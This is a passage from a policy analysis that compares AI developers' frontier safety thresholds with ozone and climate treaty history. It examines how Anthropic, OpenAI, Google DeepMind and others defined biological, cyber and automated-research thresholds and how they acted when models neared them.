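Measurement was easier for ozone than for climate. A government could calculate its own consumption of CFCs and compare it with its own limit. Global temperature is also a good measure in many ways. Knutti and colleagues point out that it has been measured well for more than a century and rises roughly in line with total carbon dioxide emissions. But the "pre-industrial" baseline is unclear because records before about 1850 are poor. Governments also still have to divide the effort among themselves.

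Costs differed even more, at least for the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, in 1985 dollars. Acting alone would still have brought benefits of $1,373 billion. Prominent analyses of the Kyoto Protocol found that the country would pay more than it gained. Sunstein considers these perceived costs and benefits the central explanation for the different outcomes. They also fit the behavior of European governments, which were cautious about acting on ozone but later took the lead on climate.

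In a reply, Magraw (2008), president of the Center for International Environmental Law, objects that this account underestimates how many more activities cause climate change and how many more measures are needed to address it. He also denies that cost-benefit analysis can meaningfully be applied to climate change. Even on Magraw's view, the number of industries that had to change helps explain why one agreement was harder than the other.

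AI has features of both the ozone and climate cases. Training compute resembles tonnes of CFCs, because developers can count it and regulators can set limits in the same unit. But nobody has a measure like ozone-depleting potential that converts operations into expected harm. "Unreasonable" risk is closer to "dangerous" interference with the climate, because defining it requires judging how much harm to accept. The ozone comparison therefore supports optimism mainly about compute triggers, especially those set high enough to affect only a few developers.

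### Agreement for different reasons

People can endorse the same principles for different moral or religious reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Some people support human rights because they consider life sacred, for example, and others because rights promote welfare. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses this idea to discuss which values to build into AI systems, but it applies equally well to rules for AI developers.

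He found the convergence among AI guidelines promising, but asked whether people agreed on what the key words meant or whether the words were "placeholders" that concealed disagreement. It does no harm if people want fairness for different reasons, but it matters much more if some think fairness only requires an unbiased procedure while others think it also covers who gains and who loses from the technology.

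Gabriel suggests that it may be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI. A real consensus would have to include people from many cultures, give concrete guidance and last after people had seen the principles in practice. A company's endorsement of safety would fail the last condition if the company abandoned its threshold the first time the threshold delayed a launch. Gabriel also notes that rights against being harmed have wider support around the world than rights to receive goods and services, but give less guidance. By analogy, governments might agree more easily on a few red lines than on a complete set of thresholds.

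### When differences are useful

Differing thresholds can serve as experiments, although all these arguments treat matching ones as the goal. The American judge Louis Brandeis made the classic argument for this in 1932, when he wrote that a single state may try out a policy without risk to the rest of the country. Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ and Korea's of 10²⁶ allow this kind of experiment. Korea has a reason to lower its threshold if evaluations of models between the two figures keep finding serious dangers, and Europe has a reason to raise its own if they find none after several years.

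The history of ozone regulation gives this view some support. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while European governments relied largely on voluntary codes. According to Sunstein, the early restrictions gave American companies a strong incentive to develop substitutes and left them with less to lose from an international rule. If every country had waited for a common limit, the substitutes might have come later. A drawback of the differing rules was that Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions.

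A more basic weakness of experiments with AI thresholds is that the worst harms may be too rare to show which threshold was better. Suppose a strict threshold in one place leaves a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lax one in another leaves 3 per cent. If the risks are independent, there is about a 67 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰ × 0.97¹⁰) that neither place suffers a catastrophe in ten years. In that case, the lax threshold would look just as safe at a lower cost. A model released in one country can also cause harm in another, so Brandeis's condition that the rest of the country bears no risk may not hold. Differing thresholds are more useful for learning about compliance costs and the quality of evaluations, which governments can observe every year.

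### What each argument predicts

Several of these arguments could be right at once, but they lead to different expectations about what companies and governments will do.

| Argument | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words conceal disagreement | Endorsers of the same principle choose different measures, levels and tests | Endorsers independently choose similar rules |
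| Endorsement is cheap | Parties weaken or delay thresholds when these become costly | Parties keep thresholds that delay profitable launches |
| Parties copy one another | Thresholds cluster around round numbers and earlier rules, even where principles differ | Thresholds match although their authors had no common model |
| Principles make bargaining possible | Thresholds move closer after joint statements, first where measurement is easy and compliance cheap | Forums keep meeting but produce no common numbers |
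| There is an overlapping consensus | Parties with different reasons interpret a rule alike and keep it once they have applied it | Parties use the same words but reach different verdicts on the same model |
| Differences are useful experiments | Parties revise thresholds in response to results elsewhere | Differences persist and nobody compares the results |

Copying and bargaining are the hardest to tell apart because both make thresholds more alike, but dates and drafting records can help. If a government adopts another's number without joint negotiation, copying is the simpler explanation. Bargaining explains more of the agreement when governments with different numbers negotiate one that none of them had used before, as they did with the 50 per cent cut in Montreal.

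## How companies' written thresholds compare

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI from the United States, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies joined later. All of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company had to write its own rules to carry this out, so comparing their safety frameworks is a fairly direct test of whether a shared promise leads to similar thresholds.

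The sentence requires companies to set thresholds, but it implies that safeguards can make a risk tolerable again, so the companies were not promising red lines. They could still decide which risks are severe, which safeguards are adequate and how to test a model.

The companies differ even on what counts as severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses "catastrophic" risk, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples and otherwise relying on the word's plain meaning. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be severe by OpenAI's definition but might not be catastrophic by Anthropic's. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept, so neither definition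 is a risk threshold. OpenAI also warns that its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with the law, may define catastrophic risk differently from the *Preparedness Framework*.

### Who published, and what the policies contain

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The comparison of written thresholds therefore covers mostly American companies and no Chinese ones.

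Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, compared with three in mid-2024. Anyone who expected the Seoul promise to produce more thresholds would have been right, although fewer than half of the twenty signatories had written any after nineteen months. Some of the nine might have included thresholds without the promise, because the EU's code of practice for AI developers and a California law both call for them.

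METR checked each framework for nine elements and found that fewer companies include the more demanding ones. All twelve companies describe some safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a plan to update the policy. Eleven promise to protect a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven promise to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it, and a company that doesn't do this could miss that a model had crossed a threshold.

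Nine companies set capability thresholds and nine give conditions for halting deployment, but they are not all the same companies. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has thresholds without a halting condition, while Naver has the reverse. Only six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

These counts treat a firm commitment and a heavily qualified one alike. They also use a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Some of Anthropic's promises to delay development now depend on what its competitors do, so it is debatable whether the company still belongs among the eight.

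### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, examined how much the same twelve companies had committed to. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations and a reason. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

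They also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion. That is 36 points above the median. The two figures would be equal if all the companies had made identical commitments, so the gap is a rough measure of how much their commitments differ. Even Anthropic could gain 20 points by adopting the others' best practices. The gap probably overstates the differences somewhat, because scoring involves judgment and the highest of twelve marks on each criterion is more likely to be one that the scorers set too high.

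The companies were most alike in what they left out. All scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and Stelling and colleagues found that they often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Even a combination of every company's best practices scored only 39 per cent on risk analysis, the part of the assessment that covers thresholds.

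A company could reasonably object that the benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the scorers, and that it describes an ideal no AI company has agreed to meet. The scores also cover only documents, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic (2026) still acknowledges these lapses on its website, but readers could not have learned of them from the policy.

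### The wording at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most detailed thresholds. The table paraphrases them in the three domains that most companies cover. Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's date from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but it was still applying the April 2025 thresholds in September. Google DeepMind's come from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, as reproduced by METR and by Anterola and colleagues.

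| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Upper: lets a well-funded team do without a world-leading specialist in developing new weapons. | High: gives novices meaningful help, beyond 2021 tools, in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people. | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". |
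| Cyberattack | No threshold. | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of significant vulnerabilities. Critical: does this against many hardened critical systems without people, or devises new attack strategies from a general goal. | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. | Thresholds for machine-learning research, which a measure based on the rate of progress could cover. |

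The companies also differ in which risks they cover. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon group nuclear and radiological weapons with biological and chemical ones. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a separate "research" category that has no threshold yet. Of these weapons, Anthropic's current list of thresholds covers only chemical and biological ones. Google DeepMind is the only one of the three with a threshold for harmful manipulation.

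### Biological and chemical weapons

The companies' wording is most similar on help for people with little training. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Magic has a threshold for non-experts, and G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, has one for a person with only introductory biology experience. These companies are evidently concerned about much the same danger, that many more people might be able to make a weapon that once required an expert.

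Some of the resemblance probably exists because the companies borrowed from one another. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for which dangers to track. Anthropic has written that it hoped its policy would inspire other companies. As with the state laws in California and New York, similar wording from these companies is not evidence that each reached the same judgment independently.

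Smaller differences could still lead to different verdicts. Anthropic's threshold requires help with both obtaining and using a weapon, while OpenAI's requires only help with creating one. A model that helped people create a weapon but not use it could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and remain below Anthropic's. The companies also describe the amount of help required with the words "significantly" and "meaningful". If a trial found that novices with the model succeeded twice as often as novices without it, evaluators could not tell from either word whether that was enough.

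Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources instead of their skills. A trained biologist with little money would count as a low-resourced actor under its wording but would not be a novice under OpenAI's, and a wealthy amateur might be the reverse. Microsoft classifies people by skill but uses different labels. According to the text in METR's comparison, Microsoft considers a person with a science or engineering education "medium-skilled". A model reaches Microsoft's "high" level if it gives such a person meaningful uplift with a known weapon, and "critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with low skills. OpenAI's "High" covers a similar group to Microsoft's, but its "Critical" does not concern low-skilled people.

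OpenAI and Anthropic set similar duties at the lower threshold but very different ones at the upper. Once a model could give novices dangerous help, both call for protections against misuse and theft of the model. Once a model could help experts with new weapons, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to recommend policies for detecting such threats early. It also recommends a higher standard for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following that standard unilaterally.

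The claim that companies agree most about novices holds for Anthropic and OpenAI, and reasonably well for several smaller companies. But Google DeepMind uses a different measure, and companies agree less about what happens when a model can help experts.

### Cyberattacks

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In version 2.2 of its policy, it described models that could greatly enhance destructive cyberattacks, but said the exact threshold and the required safeguards were not yet clear. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the company dropped the category in version 3.0 without settling the question. It has not restored the category since. Anthropic still tests models for cyber abilities, so the lack of a threshold does not mean it ignores the subject, but no test result would oblige it under the policy to add a safeguard.

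OpenAI's wording for its cyber threshold is capability-based, while Google DeepMind's is outcome-based because it depends on additional expected harm. Suppose a model can reliably break into the networks of medium-sized companies. It reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold regardless of how many criminals use it. Under Google DeepMind's wording, evaluators would also have to estimate how many additional attacks there would be, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. With 100 additional attacks a year, a success rate of 20 per cent and $1 million of damage per success, the model would add $20 million of expected harm a year. With 10,000 attacks, the same success rate and $10 million of damage per success, it would add $20 billion. The same model might therefore fall below Google DeepMind's threshold in the first case and above it in the second.

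Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's thresholds differ less than their wording suggests. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines each threshold as the minimum capabilities needed for that. OpenAI chose the capabilities in its thresholds because it believed they would meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Both companies have to link capabilities to harm, but OpenAI mostly did this when it wrote the thresholds, which makes them easier to test but liable to go out of date as attackers and defenders change. Google DeepMind leaves more of this to the people who assess each model.

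Anterola and colleagues consider OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's threshold to describe roughly the same harm. OpenAI's "Critical" has no counterpart at either of the other companies, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that a model had reached it. The three companies therefore differ most on cyberattack, mainly because OpenAI has two thresholds and the third company has none.

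All three companies endorsed the same sentence at Seoul, and it applied equally to biological and cyber risks, so it cannot explain why Anthropic wrote thresholds for biological risks but not for cyber risks. How well the companies understood each danger would have been a better predictor, since Anthropic said it deferred its cyber threshold because the right level was unclear.

### Automated AI research

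Thresholds for automated AI research are unusual because two of them contain numbers that can be compared. Companies worry about this ability because models that speed up AI development could make every other danger arrive sooner, before anyone has prepared for it.

Anthropic's threshold is met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9²). OpenAI's "Critical" level requires a fivefold pace, which by the same arithmetic would mean a gain of about 59,000-fold (9⁵) in a year.

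OpenAI gives the example of an improvement like that from its o1 model to its o3 model taking four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If automation cut the time to ten weeks, the pace would have doubled. That could satisfy Anthropic's condition but would fall well short of OpenAI's condition on speed. The model would probably have reached OpenAI's "High" level by then, but "High" requires only stronger security, while "Critical" requires a halt. Anthropic's threshold leads to closer monitoring of its internal AI work, research projects on security, checks on the model's behaviour and a published risk report reviewed by at least one outside expert.

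OpenAI's "High" threshold also differs from Anthropic's because it concerns researchers' productivity, which can rise without speeding up progress. Suppose AI assistants doubled every researcher's output just as the easy discoveries ran out, so that models kept improving at the old rate. OpenAI could judge that its "High" level had been reached, but Anthropic would not regard its own threshold as crossed, because progress would not be accelerating. Anthropic revised its wording in July 2026 partly to make this clear, having already had to correct an earlier version that readers could take as a statement about productivity. The company describes its threshold as difficult to put into practice.

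The thresholds also require different kinds of evidence. Anthropic counts a doubling that it observes or expects, while OpenAI's condition on speed requires the faster pace to last for several months. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold on the basis of expected progress, according to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Expected progress would not have met OpenAI's condition on speed, but OpenAI could have reached the same verdict by judging that it had a superhuman research agent.

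A threshold needs both a measure and a level. The companies' measures are more similar for AI research than for biology, since Anterola and colleagues believe that a measure of the rate of progress could cover the wording of all three companies. Their levels are more similar for biological help to novices, at least in wording. Whether the companies agree more on biology or AI research therefore depends on whether the measure or the level matters more.

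### Different baselines

Companies measure a model's contribution against different baselines, so the same test result can lead them to different conclusions. OpenAI compares help with biological threats to what a novice could do with unlimited use of tools from 2021. Google DeepMind compares it to a world without generative AI. Anthropic compares it to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, but uses that baseline only for its threshold for new weapons and states none for its lower threshold.

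A hypothetical trial shows how much this can matter. Suppose 10 per cent of volunteers complete a difficult technical task with the new model. Their success rates with other tools would be as follows.

| Tools without the new model | Success rate | Increase with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools from 2021 | 2% | 5 times |
| Today's tools without generative AI | 3% | 3.3 times |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 5% | 2 times |
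| Best rival models today | 9% | 1.1 times |

If evaluators regard a tripling as significant, the new model crosses the threshold against the 2021 baseline and the baseline without generative AI, but not against the 2023 baseline, even though the model and the volunteers are the same. Compared with today's rival models, it would seem to make little difference.

A fixed date prevents the threshold from drifting upward as people come to treat each new model as normal, but it becomes harder each year to test against. To reproduce 2021 conditions, evaluators would have to keep the comparison group away from the AI answers that now appear in ordinary search results. The baseline without generative AI is hard to test against for a similar reason. It also differs slightly from the 2021 baseline, because other software continues to improve and some generative models already existed in 2021.

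OpenAI and Anthropic also measure progress in AI research against different baselines. OpenAI compares the pace of progress with 2024. Anthropic uses both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen under those conditions. If larger computing budgets alone doubled the pace after 2024, OpenAI's fivefold condition would require only another two-and-a-half-fold increase. Anthropic's baseline would rise with the budgets, so its threshold would still require a doubling. For cyberattacks, OpenAI gives no baseline, while Google DeepMind again compares with a world without generative AI.

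### Companies with different kinds of threshold

Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to bring one about. This test is hard to meet because, if a person could get the same help from another company's model, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable anything, even if both were dangerous. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical risk level and the company cannot reduce the risk. The high and moderate levels depend on how much uplift a model provides.

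Microsoft uses verbal descriptions to grade models as low, medium, high or critical in each domain. It argues that these allow more flexibility while methods of assessing risk are still developing. Amazon has thresholds for much the same domains as OpenAI, and its development team applies safeguards when a model crosses one.

xAI, in contrast, relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. METR notes that Magic does too. A benchmark score combines the level and the procedure in a single rule, so two evaluators who run the same test in the same way should get the same answer. The drawback is that a good or bad score may reveal little about what a determined attacker could achieve. Anthropic gave up fixed tests in October 2024 on the grounds that they could miss new dangers or set off safeguards too early. xAI also qualifies its commitment,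 since it describes the thresholds and metrics as ones that it "may utilize".

Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks differ more from the rest. METR found no capability thresholds in either. Cohere, which mainly sells models to businesses, concentrates on harms such as malicious software, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. These are closer to the concerns of the older ethics guidelines than to the dangers that OpenAI and Anthropic track. Cohere also signed the Seoul commitments, which shows how broadly companies could interpret the word "severe".

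### Who applies the words

Companies agree most clearly that they themselves should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which leadership may reject, and a board committee oversees the process. This makes the companies' other differences harder to remove, because no outside body has the authority to make the same ruling for two companies.

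The companies also choose their own tests in all three domains. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it wants developers to make a strong argument for safety, and it concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. OpenAI combines automated tests that it can run often with slower, deeper investigations. Readers therefore cannot tell from the two policies whether the companies would reach the same verdict on a model.

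Stelling and colleagues found that most companies also leave themselves room to decide whether to take serious steps like pausing development, using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate." The same vague phrase could reflect honest uncertainty or a wish to avoid being caught breaking a promise, especially since California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

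Firm wording does not prove that a company is sincere. OpenAI's promise to halt development at its "Critical" levels is among the strictest in any of these frameworks. But when OpenAI published it in April 2025, its evaluations had found that its best models could not yet pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, so the promise did not require the company to stop any work.

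## What companies did when models neared their thresholds

A company's threshold has no effect until the company decides that a model has reached it. Companies have now had to make that decision about biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Their conduct shows what the written thresholds mean in practice, including how much proof a company wants before it acts.

### Biological weapons

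In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its policy required these filters, access controls and security measures for models able to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said the model's test results had improved so much that it could no longer confidently rule this out. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional".

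OpenAI also applied stronger biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, without proof that its model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its own threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI had written similar thresholds for help to novices, so their similar behavior is unsurprising. Google DeepMind's verdict is harder to interpret because its model may have been less helpful, its threshold may have been higher, or the company may have wanted more evidence before acting.

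The amount of evidence matters because a company that acts as a precaution effectively uses a lower threshold than the one it wrote down. If evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model can help novices make a weapon, the model has probably not crossed the written threshold. A company that acts whenever it cannot rule out a crossing might still add safeguards, depending on whether it takes "rule out" to mean a chance below 5 per cent or below 30. Two companies with identical wording could choose different cutoffs.

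Further testing has not settled whether the risk is high or low. Anthropic ran a well-resourced randomised trial after it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months after reaching that point, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026). Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the company's current policy, calls this the "grey zone".

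An earlier trial shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no comparable trial at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI as of July 2025.

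Groups this small leave a lot of uncertainty. In an invented example, three of nine people produce a workable plan without the model, and six of nine do with it. The success rate doubles, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 5.6, so the model could be hindering people or making them five times as likely to succeed. With 90 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would still run from about 1.4 to 2.8.

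Detailed grading gives more information about each participant than a pass or fail, so a real trial may do somewhat better than this. But if a company treats a doubling as its warning signal and reports a result slightly below 2 without an interval, readers have little statistical reason to count it as a pass. The company has to rely on judgement, and a written plan is still far from a working weapon.

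Anthropic has since become more certain about its lower threshold. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, put the model above the threshold for help with known weapons and, "with some uncertainty", below the threshold for new weapons.

Anthropic had participants use its next model, Mythos 5.2, on demanding scientific tasks. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

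Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the upper threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not explained what higher number would have changed its conclusion. The objection is fair, because the estimated time saved had risen by almost 80 per cent since the earlier model, and readers could not tell from the published threshold alone whether the right response was to add safeguards or do nothing.

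The threshold had also changed that year. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it used to cover models that could "significantly help" people seeking new weapons, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant people but concluded that they did not meet the new wording. That conclusion would have been much harder to reach under the old wording. Anthropic said it made the change to follow the danger that concerned it more closely. This is plausible, since significant help with one step of a project may not remove the need for an expert in another.

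### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the better test of whether companies need a shared threshold to behave alike, because OpenAI had thresholds for them and Anthropic did not. In April 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its "High" level. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had strong cyber abilities, but the company's policy had no level for them.

Anthropic restricted its strongest models anyway. It released its September model in two forms. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, which had filters against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations had direct access to Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters. Anthropic reported that this model had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any it had released and substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the report. It therefore chose a wider safety margin for Fable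 5.1, accepting that the filters would block some harmless requests.

The arrangement continued with the next release. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version through verification programmes.

So the lack of a threshold was a poor predictor of whether Anthropic would limit access. The company may have been responding to the danger, or to the risk of being blamed if criminals used its model. Either motive could lead companies to adopt similar safeguards without agreeing on a threshold.

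However, restrictions that aren't tied to a threshold are easier to change. Anthropic let all users search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, a model with better cyber skills than its predecessors. Such searches help both people who defend software and people who attack it. Anthropic may have made the right choice, since defenders need these tools, but outsiders had no standard in the policy to judge it by. Access limits also govern only who may use a finished model, and Anthropic had made no promise about cyber abilities comparable to OpenAI's commitment to halt development at "Critical".

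### Automated AI research

Anthropic gave two official answers in two days on whether its threshold for automated AI research had been met. In a system card published on 9 November 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. On 10 November it told investors, in an amendment to its prospectus, that the company had met the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the first was about one model and the second was about expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress.

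The threshold is met if a model could replace the company's research staff or if the pace of progress doubles. The evaluator METR (2026) supported the company on the first point. It considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. But the pace of progress depends on the whole company and on a series of models, so a verdict on one model is weak evidence about it.

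AI had been close to doubling the speed of Anthropic's research for months. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

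At that rate, a year of work would bring 1.97 years of ordinary progress, about 11 days short of a doubling. That difference is far too small to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by that date.

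METR also investigated the acceleration more broadly, with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's best estimate, which was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The low end of that range would put Anthropic well below its threshold, and the high end would put it far above.

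The choice of baseline adds to the difficulty. METR's baseline period ended in October 2025, while Anthropic's baseline excludes progress made with significant help from AI. If AI was already speeding up research during METR's period, doubling METR's baseline rate would be more than a doubling by Anthropic's definition. Anthropic was fairly confident in August that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up. If so, the two comparisons would be more alike.

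Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) applied the policy's two conditions: a doubled pace and a plausible link to automation. Mowshowitz reacted more angrily to the system card published three days later, accusing the company of gaslighting its readers because METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times.

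Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations. Benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces the models, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. In early November, Anthropic admitted to investors that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and the prospectus did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

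Anthropic's response was modest. In the filing, it told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic's policy called mainly for monitoring and research, including using AI to look for security threats from staff or from AI systems.

Anthropic also planned internal testing that could find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public reward programmes combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this on 6 October, five weeks before it declared the threshold met. Some of the work triggered by the declaration was therefore already finished, and the declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

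If Anthropic had been required to pause, it would have had a strong reason to prefer the estimate of 1.97. It was also selling shares at the time, and companies selling shares must tell investors about important risks. Either the absence of a required pause or the duty to inform investors might explain why Anthropic was willing to announce a crossing based on forecasts, so the case is weak evidence that it would be as frank about a threshold with more serious consequences for the company.

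### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic repeatedly revised its thresholds and duties while making these decisions. The table lists the main changes that Anthropic has recorded on its website. It also lists changes to the exceptions, taken from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
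|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Linked capability levels to required safeguards. Allowed looser restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widened the exception to cover a rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Extended the time between evaluations from three months to six. |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes. Split the AI research threshold in two. |
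| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separated the company's own promises from recommendations for the whole industry. |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause. |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of risk reports. |
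| 3.3 | May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again. |

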